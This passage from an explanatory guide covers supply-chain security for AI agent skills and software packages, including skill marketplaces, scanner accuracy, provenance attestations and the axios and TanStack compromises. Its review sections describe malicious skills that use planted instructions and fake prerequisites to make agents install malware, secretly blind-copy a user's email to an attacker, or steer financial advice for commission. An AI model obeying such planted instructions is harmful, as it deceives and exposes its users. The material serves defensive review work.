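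For the test, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills. They agreed on all but 11, and the final list had 1,586 dependencies, made up of 436 packages, 708 skills and 442 uses of services. The team scored each tool by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported dependencies that are real) and recall (the share of real dependencies that the tool reports). SkillDepAnalyzer scored 0.95 out of a possible 1, while ScanCode, the best of five ordinary SBOM tools, scored 0.25.

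Much of that gap was inevitable. Ordinary SBOM tools look for packages, which made up only 27.5% of the dependencies in the test. A tool that found every package with no false positives would have had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.275, giving an F1 of about 0.43 (2 × 1 × 0.275 ÷ (1 + 0.275)).

On packages alone, SkillDepAnalyzer scored 0.93 and the best ordinary tool, Microsoft's sbom-tool, scored 0.58. This comparison is fairer, but it still favours SkillDepAnalyzer, because the other tools are designed to read manifests and lockfiles rather than install commands in the middle of a paragraph. The team that built SkillDepAnalyzer also set the rules for what counted as a dependency. Even so, a company that runs an ordinary SBOM tool on its skills folder will miss many of the dependencies.

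DeepSeek-v4-pro, a language model asked to do the extraction, was not an easy substitute. It scored 0.52 overall, partly because it reported things that a skill mentioned but did not need. The researchers tried only this model with one fixed prompt, so other models or prompts may do better.

### Missing versions and shared names

Jia and colleagues then ran their tool on 1.43 million public skills from SkillsMP. Nearly all had the required name and description, but only 20.12% included a version and 11.25% a licence. Just 1.40% had a field for dependencies, although the tool found that 36.60% depended directly on a package, another skill or a service.

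Names are a poor way to identify skills. Of the 1.43 million skills, 58.73% shared a name with at least one other, and 99.31% of those had different contents. If someone published a warning about a malicious skill called `invoice-matching`, the analyst could not tell from the name whether it was the one she used. She could compare hashes if the warning included one and she had recorded her own skill's hash.

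### How far a skill's dependencies extend

Skills in the study inherited 71.87% of their npm packages and 73.33% of their PyPI packages from other skills they reuse. For example, 1,495 skills directly require rimraf, an npm package for deleting files and folders, and another 5,160 inherit it.

Jia and colleagues measure this growth with a ratio they call amplification, which is the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. In one extreme case, a skill called `windows-95-web-designer` references three other skills and no packages, but following those references leads to 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages. Subtracting the three direct dependencies leaves 1,935 transitive ones, or 645 for every direct one.

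Most skills are nothing like this. The median amplification is 0.5, so a skill with four direct dependencies typically brings in two more. Looking up only the components a skill names will often be nearly enough. But amplification rises to 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th, so about one skill in ten brings in at least 23 further components for each one it names.

These numbers count everything a skill could cause an agent to open or install. An agent normally opens another skill only when a task requires it, so a single task would probably not install all 1,754 packages. The inventory should still cover all of them, because nobody knows in advance which tasks the agent will get.

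### Exposure to axios is not infection

Jia and colleagues also looked for axios, which had the malicious release in March 2026. They found that 3,413 of the skills they examined, about one in 420, depended on it. Of these, 3,345 (98.01%) inherited it from another skill, so someone who read only the skill itself would not have known that it depended on axios.

The researchers traced the exposure of the 3,413 skills to unpinned install commands, such as `npm install axios`, which don't specify a version. Someone who ran that command in January got an ordinary copy. An agent could have received the malicious release only by running the command while that release was available, so the 3,413 skills did not necessarily install it. The command remains a risk because it could fetch the next malicious release. To find out what a particular machine received, an investigator needs its lockfile, installation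 logs or a scan from the time.

Inherited dependencies mattered less when the study compared skills with security companies' reports of malicious skills. It linked 194 skills to those reports, only 26 of them through dependencies alone. Checking the skills themselves against the reports would have caught the other 168.

### The invoice agent's inventory

In the hypothetical finance department, a colleague from IT spends two days in December making an inventory. She scans the server and the analyst's laptop, creates a lockfile, goes through the agent's skills folder, and asks which accounts the agent uses. The complete list has 61 packages. These are some of its entries:

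| Component | Version and source | How it came in | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF package | 4.2.0 on the server, 4.0.1 on the laptop; PyPI | The analyst installed it in January | Everything the service account can reach |
| Compression package | 1.8.2; PyPI | The font package needs it | Everything the service account can reach |
| Exchange-rate package | 0.9.3; PyPI | A coding agent added it on 2 November | Everything the service account can reach |
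| Invoice-matching skill | Source unknown; folder hash taken on 9 December | The analyst copied it by hand | Whatever the agent can reach, through its instructions and script |
| MCP server | Commit 7be41c; author's repository | The analyst installed it in January | The ledger, including marking invoices as paid |
| Language model | Hosted service; the provider controls changes | The gateway library calls it | The text of every invoice |

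Each entry also names a person who can switch the component off. A scan can keep the package entries current if it runs after every change to the server, but a person has to update the entries for skills and services.

By CISA's demanding standard, readers of a list like this should be able to conclude that the organisation is safe from a newly reported flaw if the affected component is not listed. The department can test its inventory before anything goes wrong. One person picks a package from deep in the server's installed files. A colleague who did not build the agent then has fifteen minutes, using only the inventory, to find out which machines have the package, in which version, why it is there, what it can reach and who can switch it off. The first person also names a package that the department doesn't have, and the colleague should be able to say with confidence that it is absent.

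The department's list would pass this test for ordinary Python packages but fail for any compiled library inside the PDF package, because nobody has checked what that package bundles. Until someone does, the PDF package's entry needs the note "bundled code unknown".

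## Reviewing a package or skill before letting it in

The finance department should worry about the invoice-matching skill in its inventory, because nobody knows where it came from and it directs an agent that can mark invoices as paid. The analyst read the skill in January, but the agent only printed a list for her then. In December the colleague from IT reviews the skill again as if it were a new proposal.

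She works through five questions: whether the department needs the component, who publishes it, what it requests, what its code and instructions do, and what it fetches from elsewhere. She asks the quick questions first because a bad answer can save hours of reading code.

### Whether the department needs it

The company could instead do without the component, use something it already has, or write a replacement. None of these options is attractive for the PDF package, which does a difficult job that the agent cannot skip. The skill is only five steps in plain English, a short script and a page about currencies, so the department could write its own in an afternoon. It is a bad sign if a component does far more than the task requires, or if nobody can name a person who needs it.

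The colleague continues the review anyway, because the skill has been handling the company's invoices for eleven months and she wants to know what it has done with them.

### Who publishes it

A skill may come from a company's official collection, from a developer with years of public work, or from an account created last week. The account's other listings are worth a few minutes' review, because attackers tend to publish in bulk. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills on two marketplaces and traced 85 of them to one publisher. Each of the 85 posed as a skill for a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines. In the text, the publisher assured users that nobody would transmit their credentials, while the skill downloaded and ran a script from the internet.

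*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration on ClawHub, where two accounts had published 569 of the 703 malicious skills collected for the study. Other warning signs are a brand name that doesn't match the account and a series of nearly identical listings.

Even a correct publisher name can be misleading. On 29 October 2026, users of the AI code editor Cursor could download an extension that carried the name of Anthropic's Claude Code but did not come from Anthropic. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker had used a stolen credential to place altered copies on the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension differed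 from the genuine one in only one file.

That file added the attacker's login key to the machine, tried to open a lasting connection and sent back details about the computer. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the attacker still could not have logged in to most machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on remote login. OpenSourceMalware at first believed that the copy came from Open VSX, the public registry behind Cursor's marketplace, but Cursor later established that Open VSX never had it. So comparing the file's hash with the one on Open VSX would probably have exposed the fake, which checking the name could not do. (Signed provenance is meant to make such comparisons routine.)

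### Download counts and stars

In February 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that ClawHub's rankings were a poor guide to whether a skill was safe. According to the blog of ClawSouls, a company with its own scanner to promote, O'Reilly published a skill with a back door and used bots to push its download count above 4,000, which was possible because ClawHub's counter accepted requests without a login. The skill became the most downloaded on the site, and developers in seven countries then ran it.

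This shows that attackers could fake the counts, but not how often they do. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, mentions numerous malicious skills that had collected significant download counts before their removal. However, the same report found critical problems in none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, but in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from ClawHub. Popularity may therefore be some evidence of safety, although the two samples come from different sites.

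*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results on ClawHub, where over 90% of highly popular skills failed its audit. But the system blocks a skill that fails any single check, so a blocked skill is not necessarily malicious.

Even an accurate count measures only installations, and most people who install something don't read it. Attackers can manipulate stars too, as ClawSouls points out. A team might reasonably use a high count to choose between two skills that have both passed a review, but it is not a reason to skip the review.

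### What it asks for

An invoice-matching skill needs to read invoices and a bank export, but it doesn't need the user's passwords or the ability to change which programs start with the computer. If a component requests more access than its task requires, the department can reject it or grant narrower access, such as a read-only login or a single folder.

Snyk's scan gives some idea of which features point to malice:

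| What the scan found in the skill | All ClawHub skills | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords or keys written into the text | 0.7% | 32% |
| Unsafe handling of passwords or keys | 7.1% | 63% |
| Code or instructions loaded from an outside address | 2.9% | 21% |
| Changes to system services | 7.6% | 39.5% |
| Content fetched from third parties | 17.7% | 54% |
| Direct access to money | 8.7% | 10% |

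Direct access to money is about as common in ordinary skills as in malicious ones, so it is little evidence of the author's intentions. It matters to a finance department because it determines how expensive a mistake or an attack would be. The last column is also biased, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed only skills that their own scanner had flagged. Malicious skills that behave differently may be missing.

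### What the code and instructions do

A package review starts with the code that runs without anyone calling it: the build program, any install script, and the files that Python executes at startup. The reviewer then looks for code that opens network connections, handles passwords, or reads files unrelated to its task. Scrambled text that the program decodes and executes is a bad sign. Hardly anyone will read an entire PDF library, and compiled code isn't readable without its source, so for a large package the reviewer has to rely partly on other evidence.

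A skill is usually short enough to read in full. The reviewer should open every file as raw text, because a formatted web page can hide comments that the agent still reads. O'Reilly's skill looked clean on ClawHub because the site mainly displayed `SKILL.md`, and the harmful instructions were in another file. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 84.2% of the problems were in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% were in program files.

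The same study found that comparing a skill's documentation with its behaviour was most productive. Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 could do something that a reader could not have inferred from the public description, most often connect to an undocumented address. *SkillProbe* turns this comparison into a procedure. It lists every resource that the documentation mentions and the type of access, for example "invoices, read", then makes the same kind of list from the code and looks for differences.

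Some of the malicious skills were crude. One, presented as a calculator, gave an outsider control of the machine. Others were easier to miss. In one case, the attacker copied a genuine presentation skill and added three lines to the original 484. Those lines instructed the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. A tired reader could easily overlook the addition, but comparing the file with the original in a diff program would have shown it at once.

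An email skill told the agent to send blind copies of messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. Instructions to keep something from the user have few innocent explanations. Threatening language and claims that the skill's rules override all others also deserve suspicion.

The reviewer can also run the component in a sandbox with fake passwords and watch what it tries to do. This shows only what the component does during the test, so an attack that waits for a certain date or command may not appear.

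### What it fetches from elsewhere

Of the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*'s real-world collection, 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. Their instructions list a helper program as a requirement and link to it, and the agent or user installs it to continue the task. Because the helper is the malware, the skill's own files may contain no malicious code.

A reviewer should stop if a package or skill requires downloading a program from an unfamiliar address, particularly in a password-protected archive. If the program supposedly comes from a known company, that company's own site should offer it.

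Other skills fetch text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one from Moltbook, a website for AI agents, that regularly checked for and downloaded new versions of its own instructions. They did not report an attack, but Moltbook's operator could have given new instructions to every agent that used the skill. (The section on updates also covers skills that change after review.) Even an ordinary web page can be dangerous because it may contain a prompt injection, which is text that an AI agent reads as an instruction although its user never gave it.

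The colleague finds something similar in the invoice-matching skill. The file `currencies.md` tells the agent to look up the day's exchange rates in a table on somebody's personal website. The analyst missed this in January because she read only `SKILL.md`. Her thirty test invoices were all domestic, so the agent never opened the currency file either. The table contains only exchange rates, but whoever controls the page could add an instruction that the agent might follow, and the agent can now mark invoices as paid.

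The department can reasonably handle such a link by removing it, keeping a checked copy of the content, or treating the website's owner as another publisher to investigate.

### ClawHavoc and later campaigns

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent with broad access to its user's computer. In early February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills there, in a campaign it called ClawHavoc. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many skills in these early attacks used a fake prerequisite to make the agent install a program that steals data from Macs, and sent Windows users to a different download. Unit 42 also describes a separate group of skills that stole the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

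Other counts from the same period range from 76 to 1,184, largely because they measure different things. Reports usually give Koi's 341 as about 12% of the 2,857 skills then live on ClawHub. A later count reached 824, after more skills had appeared. The security company Antiy counted 1,184, but that includes past uploads that were no longer available. Snyk confirmed only 76 among 3,984 skills because its researchers checked by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Of these numbers, Koi's comes closest to the risk a visitor to ClawHub faced at the time.

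ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that runs many antivirus engines, and with a tool called ClawScan. It removed the skills from the first campaigns or marked them as malicious. But between February and May, Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two offered help with a trading website and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to deliver data-stealing programs.

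Another of the five, money-radar, was presented as an adviser on banks and brokers. Before answering any financial question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its operator's server, and the operator could change that list at any time. The agent then recommended products through links that earned the operator a commission. Antivirus engines look for harmful programs, so they aren't designed to catch biased advice. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

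Attackers have kept targeting skills since then. In *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November on findings by the security company Acronis. The skills posed as utilities and installed data-stealing programs, trojans and cryptocurrency miners.

### How many skills are malicious

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and scanned 31,132 of them after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. The 26.1% figure that Li and colleagues cite is the share of scanned skills with a vulnerability.

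The 26.1% figure covers more than malicious skills, because the study uses "vulnerability" for deliberate attacks, careless code, and habits that could become dangerous, such as failing to pin a dependency's version. The researchers say their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. It flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, many of which contain attack-like code for legitimate reasons. Of all skills, 5.2% had patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malice, but the scanner assigned that rating automatically, and nobody confirmed what the skills' authors intended.

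Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tried to establish which skills were actually malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious code and text, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran every candidate in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then examined these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

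This is a minimum, because each test lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers re-examined 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off during the test. The study does not show that these skills were malicious. If all of them were, and the sample was typical, the collection would contain about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4% of the total.

The 12% on ClawHub is still much higher, but it comes from one marketplace during a campaign. The other two sites mostly index projects that are already public on GitHub. Someone choosing a skill today can't know which of these rates applies, and the rate greatly affects how likely a scanner's warning is to be correct.

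### What scanners find and miss

*MalSkillBench* tested 12 detectors, counting two modes of the same tool separately, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Attackers wrote 703 of the malicious skills, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. A language model generated the remaining 3,214 by adding known kinds of attack to ordinary skills. A coding agent ran each generated skill in a sandbox, and the researchers kept the skill only if system monitoring or a second model confirmed the attack.

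The skills treated as benign were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed the site's screening. Given what O'Reilly and Unit 42 found there, a few of them may not be benign.

Detectors that used a language model to read the instructions and code together generally found the most attacks but raised many false alarms. Sentry's Skill Scanner in its full mode missed 64 malicious skills and flagged 937 benign ones, while VirusTotal missed 3,093 malicious skills and flagged four benign ones.

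The researchers also tried tools made for other purposes. Code scanners for packages look for dangerous commands, known malware and suspicious dependencies, so they find little when the attack is written in ordinary sentences. One of them, GuardDog, caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. Another, OSSGadget, caught 97.3%, but it also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 benign skills.

Prompt-injection detectors look for text that gives instructions to a model. Skills consist of such instructions, so DataSentinel flagged 3,979 of the benign ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged six benign skills but detected only 12.9% of the attacks. A malicious instruction to install a helper program can look just like normal documentation.

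When a code scanner was combined with a prompt-injection detector, flagging skills that triggered either tool produced too many false alarms, and flagging only those that triggered both usually missed most attacks. Neither kind of tool checks whether an action fits the skill's purpose. A skill that manages passwords may need to read a password file, for example, but one that makes slides has no good reason to.

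Results also depend on which attacks the test includes. VirusTotal found 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones, most of which delivered malware that antivirus engines could recognise. It found three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials in other ways. ClawHub's use of VirusTotal is therefore a good defence against another attack like ClawHavoc, but not against attacks that don't use recognisable malware.

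The studies report very different rates of prompt injection, probably mostly because they define it differently. Snyk's report found it in 91% of confirmed malicious skills, while *MalSkillBench* found only 12 real skills out of 703 that targeted the agent's goals or rules. Snyk's definition includes any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which would cover many fake prerequisites.

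### What an alarm means when malicious skills are rare

Sentry's scanner had the best overall result in the benchmark. It caught 3,880 of 3,944 malicious skills (98.4%) and wrongly flagged 937 of 4,000 benign ones (23.4%). The paper's abstract links the 98.4% detection rate to attacks in code, but the figure also covers skills that attack only through instructions.

About half the skills in the benchmark are malicious, which is nothing like a real marketplace. In the collection of 98,380, where 157 were confirmed as malicious, the same rates would give:

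- True finds: 157 × 0.984 ≈ 154
- False alarms: 98,223 × 0.234 ≈ 23,000

That is about 150 false alarms for every malicious skill found. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person nearly two years. At ClawHub's rate of 341 malicious skills in 2,857, the same scanner would find 335 malicious skills and raise 589 false alarms, or fewer than two per find. The scanner performs equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of skills that are malicious.

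The same calculation for four of the detectors gives these results:

| Detector | Share of malicious skills caught | False alarms per find at 157 in 98,380 | False alarms per find at 341 in 2,857 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 149 | 1.8 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 112 | 1.3 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 45 | 0.5 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 2.9 | 0.03 |

VirusTotal's alarms are the most likely to be correct, but it misses nearly four in five malicious skills. If 4% of the skills in the larger collection were actually malicious, Sentry would raise about six false alarms for each one it caught, instead of 149.

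A clean result from Sentry's scanner is more informative than an alarm. If almost one in eight skills were malicious, as on ClawHub, only about one in 350 of those that passed the scan would be. This is probably too optimistic, because the generated attacks were not designed to evade these scanners. A real attacker can test a skill against a public scanner before publishing it. The false-alarm rate may also differ for obscure skills, since the benchmark used only popular ones.

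### Scanning, reading, an approved list or refusal

A scan takes minutes and catches known malware and copies of earlier attacks, but it also flags some harmless skills. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would shut out thousands of honest authors, but a department choosing among a dozen invoice skills can drop the flagged ones and lose very little.

Human reading is slower. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that labelling 500 skills by hand took two person-months, which is roughly forty minutes per skill. A person can judge whether an instruction makes sense for the task, which many scanners do badly. But people overlook things in long files, and a large package would take far longer than forty minutes. The department can't read all 61 of its packages, so the time is better spent on the small components that can move money or access confidential data.

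With an internal approved list, company machines install only components that someone has already reviewed, so one review can serve many teams. Such a list would have stopped the coding agent from adding the exchange-rate package on 2 November until a person had reviewed it. It would also block invented package names and lookalikes. Each entry needs an exact version or hash, because an entry for "axios" without one would also have allowed the malicious release.

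The drawback is the work of keeping the list current. If approval takes three weeks, people will copy folders by hand, as the analyst did, and those copies won't be on the list.

Refusing a component protects the department even from problems that no review would have found. But the department must then do without it or write a replacement, which will have bugs too. Refusing is therefore much easier for a page of instructions than for a PDF reader.

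A company like the analyst's could sensibly scan everything, reject flagged components unless someone needs them enough to investigate, and have a person read every skill that can affect payments. It would then add whatever passes to the approved list.

### The decision on the invoice-matching skill

The colleague scans the skill, and the result is clean. She then spends forty minutes reading all three files. The script opens PDFs and prints a table, as described, and makes no network connections. The only problem in the files is the link to the exchange-rate page, which the scanner did not flag because fetching exchange rates is normal for an invoice skill.

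She refuses the copy rather than deleting the link and approving the rest, because nobody knows who wrote the skill, so there is no one to report a bug to and no original to compare it with. A replacement would also be easy to write. The analyst spends an afternoon writing a new skill that gets its rates from the package already on the server, which still needs its own review. The colleague reads the new skill and records its hash on the approved list.

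She decides differently about the PDF package. It has a known publisher and a long public history, and replacing it would take far too long. She scans it, reads its build program and the parts that open files or network connections, and approves only version 4.2.0. The analyst's laptop still has 4.0.1 and needs to be upgraded. Her review did not cover the package's bundled code, so the inventory keeps its note about it.

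## Checking where a release came from

The colleague read the PDF package's code in its public repository, but the department's server installs a file from PyPI. She could not tell from her review whether the maintainers built that file from the code she read. Somebody could have altered it on the way, as happened to the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

### From source code to installed file

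A typical release goes through four steps:

1. A maintainer saves a change to the source code, called a commit, in a repository.
2. A build system fetches the code, along with the tools and dependencies it needs, and produces a package file.
3. A person or the build system uploads the file to the registry.
4. The registry, or a cache that holds copies of its files, delivers the package to whoever installs it.

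An attacker can interfere with any of these. With a stolen GitHub account, they can change the source. Hostile code in the build system can add something to the package that is not in the repository. A stolen publishing key lets the attacker skip the repository and the build and upload anything. Someone who controls a cache can replace a good file after it is published.

A lockfile's hash lets a user detect later changes to a package file, but it doesn't help if the first file installed was already malicious. To check the steps before installation, a user needs provenance, which is evidence of which source code, build system and publisher a release came from.

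A package's own description is poor evidence of where it came from, because the publisher can write anything there. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* notes that plain-crypto-js, which carried the axios trojan, listed the author and repository of crypto-js, the genuine package it imitated.

### Stored keys and trusted publishing

Maintainers have traditionally published with a stored key, a long string that the registry accepts in place of a password. The key may stay on a laptop or in a build system for months, and anyone who copies it can publish from anywhere. Attackers used a stolen key of this kind to publish the malicious litellm releases.

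Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored key. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and release process may publish the package. When that process runs, the build system issues it a short-lived identity token, a signed statement of which repository and process is running. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's settings and accepts the upload if they match. Technical documents often call this OIDC, after the standard for such tokens. According to Datadog Security Labs, npm advises maintainers to use trusted publishing instead of stored tokens and to require two-factor authentication for publishing.

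A thief who searches a maintainer's laptop will then find no publishing key, but any code that runs inside the release process can still use that process's permission to publish.

### What an attestation contains

An attestation is a signed statement about a release. npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes two kinds. The build environment supplies a provenance attestation, which links the package to its source code and build instructions. The registry generates a publish attestation when an authorised user publishes the package.

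Without its technical wrapping, the provenance attestation for the analyst's PDF package might look like this:

```yaml
file: example_pdf-4.2.0-py3-none-any.whl
sha256: 5d41...
repository: github.com/example/pdf-reader
commit: 8c1f02...
release process: release.yml, main branch
build system: GitHub Actions, on GitHub's own machines
```

The hash ties the statement to one exact file. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) shows an npm package's statement in the real format, which also starts with the package's name and hash.

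With ordinary signing, a maintainer has to guard a private key for years, and users have to work out which key is genuine. Sigstore, an open-source signing project that npm and GitHub use, avoids both problems. The build system creates a key for one use and sends its identity token to Sigstore. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the key to the repository and release process named in the token, rather than to a person. The build system signs the attestation with that key, and a public log records the signature.

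*Are we attested yet?*, a website that tracks attestations, recommends that users of npm 9.5.0 or later check their installed packages by running `npm audit signatures`. If a package passes, its signature is valid and belongs to that file. The command cannot check whether the package came from the repository the user expected, because it has no information about which one that is. An attacker can build a malicious package in a new repository and get a valid attestation for it.

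The colleague therefore needs something to compare the attestation with. She can take the repository's address from the project's website, look up which process built earlier releases, and record both in the inventory. For version 4.2.0, she checks that the file's hash matches the one in the attestation, and that the repository and release process named there match the inventory. If version 4.3.0 comes from a different process or has no attestation, somebody should ask the maintainers why before installing it.

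### The SLSA build levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open standard that grades how well a build resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build system that produces and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
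| 3 | A hardened build system that isolates each build | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 is enough to expose an impostor like plain-crypto-js, which could not have produced an attestation from the real crypto-js repository. But code that gets into a level 2 build may be able to interfere with other builds or use the build's signing identity.

SLSA Level 3 rules this out. The SLSA project explains in its analysis of the TanStack attack that no build may plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, access the platform's secrets, or influence the environment of a later build.

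GitHub's attestations alone provide level 2, according to its documentation. A project can reach level 3 by building its releases with a reusable workflow, a shared process that GitHub keeps separate from the project's own. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared process instead of each developer.

### axios: a release without its usual attestation

In March 2026, someone posing as a company's founder invited Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, to a Slack workspace full of plausible staff profiles. In a later video meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was a remote-access trojan. Solar Designer's *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Saayman's account.

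The attacker used his access to publish axios 1.14.1 shortly after midnight UTC on 31 March. About forty minutes later, he published 0.30.4 for users of the older branch. npm removed both after roughly three hours. By then, one of them had reached the system that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, and the company had to replace its signing certificates.

*Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) compares the registry's records for the last good release, 1.14.0, and the malicious one, 1.14.1. The good release came from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, while the malicious one came directly from Saayman's account, which now had an unfamiliar email address. SafeDep also found that 1.14.1 lacked the provenance attestation that 1.14.0 had, and that the axios repository had no tag (a label marking a release's code) for 1.14.1.

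Anyone could have seen these signs without reading code. Reading axios's JavaScript source would have helped less, because the attacker didn't change it and only added a dependency.

The contrast may not have existed for 0.30.4, because Saayman had set up trusted publishing only for the 1.x releases. The older branch still relied on a long-lived token, so a direct upload was not unusual.

npm accepted 1.14.1 without an attestation because, as VentureBeat reported, the registry had no rule requiring one. Setting up trusted publishing had added a safer way to publish but left the old one available. Saayman had two-factor authentication on, but it did not help once the attacker controlled his computer.

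*Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), a post in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland by a Node.js maintainer whom the same campaign targeted, argues that provenance would have made the malicious release look more credible, because the attacker was acting as the real maintainer and the signature would have been genuine. The post is wrong about what happened with axios 1.14.1, since axios used trusted publishing and the attacker bypassed it.

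The attacker also had Saayman's GitHub account, and could perhaps have sent the same change through the real release process, which would have given it valid provenance. But that would have left a public commit for the other maintainers to notice.

### TanStack: malicious releases with valid attestations

TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building websites, with millions of downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, and all 84 had valid attestations. Installing any of them ran a program that looked for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys.

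TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack to an automated check that measured how each proposed change would affect package size. To measure this, the check had to build an outsider's code, which it did in TanStack's own environment on GitHub without waiting for anyone's approval. The developer who wrote the check had recognised the danger and tried to give the build read-only permissions.

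Those permissions did not cover the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages to make later builds faster. TanStack's size check and its release process shared a cache. The attacker proposed a change whose code put altered files there, under the label the release process would look for. They then emptied the proposal and closed it, so it looked harmless, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

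Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release process and loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then began to run inside a genuine TanStack release. Since the release process was allowed to publish to npm, the code could take the process's identity token and upload the malicious packages directly. npm and Sigstore accepted the token because it was real.

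The resulting attestations correctly identified the build system, the repository and the release process. If the colleague had compared them with the expected values in her inventory, they would have matched.

The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both runs of the release process failed and skipped their normal publishing step, yet new packages still appeared on npm. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught this within minutes. TanStack had no such alert, and the standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether a run succeeded. TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after it began. It admits it was lucky, because an attack that didn't break the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

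The attack on TanStack was part of a larger campaign. The malware spread itself using stolen credentials, and SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted more than 170 affected npm packages, including 65 from the automation company UiPath. The attacker also published malicious versions of two Python packages, mistralai and guardrails-ai, without using either project's release process, and nobody has established how.

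Mistral's repository had no tag for the malicious version, 2.4.6, so a simple comparison with the repository could have exposed it. Other releases in the same campaign would have passed a provenance check.

### The dispute over level 3

Many reports described the TanStack attestations as level 3. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, which detected the attack, called them "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". If that were right, the highest build level would have failed to stop the kind of tampering it is meant to prevent.

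The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. It says the attack broke all three isolation rules of level 3, and that a build system following those rules would have blocked the poisoned cache. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but it also wrote the definition. TanStack reports that one build altered what another loaded from their shared cache, which supports the project's account.

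The attestation for axios 1.14.0 has the label `slsa.dev/provenance/v1`, which identifies the document's format, not the SLSA level. To find the level, a user has to look up what the build system guarantees.

Getting the definition right does not make the department much safer. If a project uses npm's built-in provenance, its users get level 2, however carefully they check it. Using GitHub's reusable workflow might not have protected TanStack either, if the new process had loaded files from the same cache.

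### What level 3 cannot show

A level 3 attestation is strong evidence that a build system turned a particular version of the source into a particular package, but it is not evidence that the source is safe.

On 1 June 2026, an attacker took over a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's cloud-services packages. Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* describes how the attacker pushed malicious code to GitHub and started the existing release process, which republished 32 packages with valid provenance. Even perfect isolation between builds would not have stopped this, because the malicious code was already in the source that the build system packaged.

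Level 3 also doesn't establish whether the package's dependencies are safe, whether the code has known flaws, or whether the maintainer meant to publish it. Even the unsafe size check that let the attacker into TanStack's environment is outside SLSA's scope.

Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a track for source code. It records how a change entered the repository, including who was involved and whether the change went through the required review. A company could accept only packages whose source and build records both meet its requirements.

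Such a rule might well have caught the Red Hat releases, because the attacker's commits were not on any branch of the project. But a side project with one maintainer has nobody else to review changes, so a company that insisted on review would have to reject many of the packages it uses.

### Rebuilding a package independently

Users can also install a copy of the package that someone else has built from the same source on separate machines. An independent rebuilder would not have loaded TanStack's poisoned cache, so its packages would have been clean. It could not have built axios 1.14.1, because the repository contained no such version. But it would have built the Red Hat attacker's code into the packages, just as the original build system did.

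If a build is reproducible, anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets exactly the same file, and a difference between the original and the rebuilt copy is a sign of tampering. Many builds produce different files for innocent reasons. They may write the current date into the file, for example, or use whichever compiler version is on the machine. Someone has to remove these differences before a mismatch can indicate tampering.

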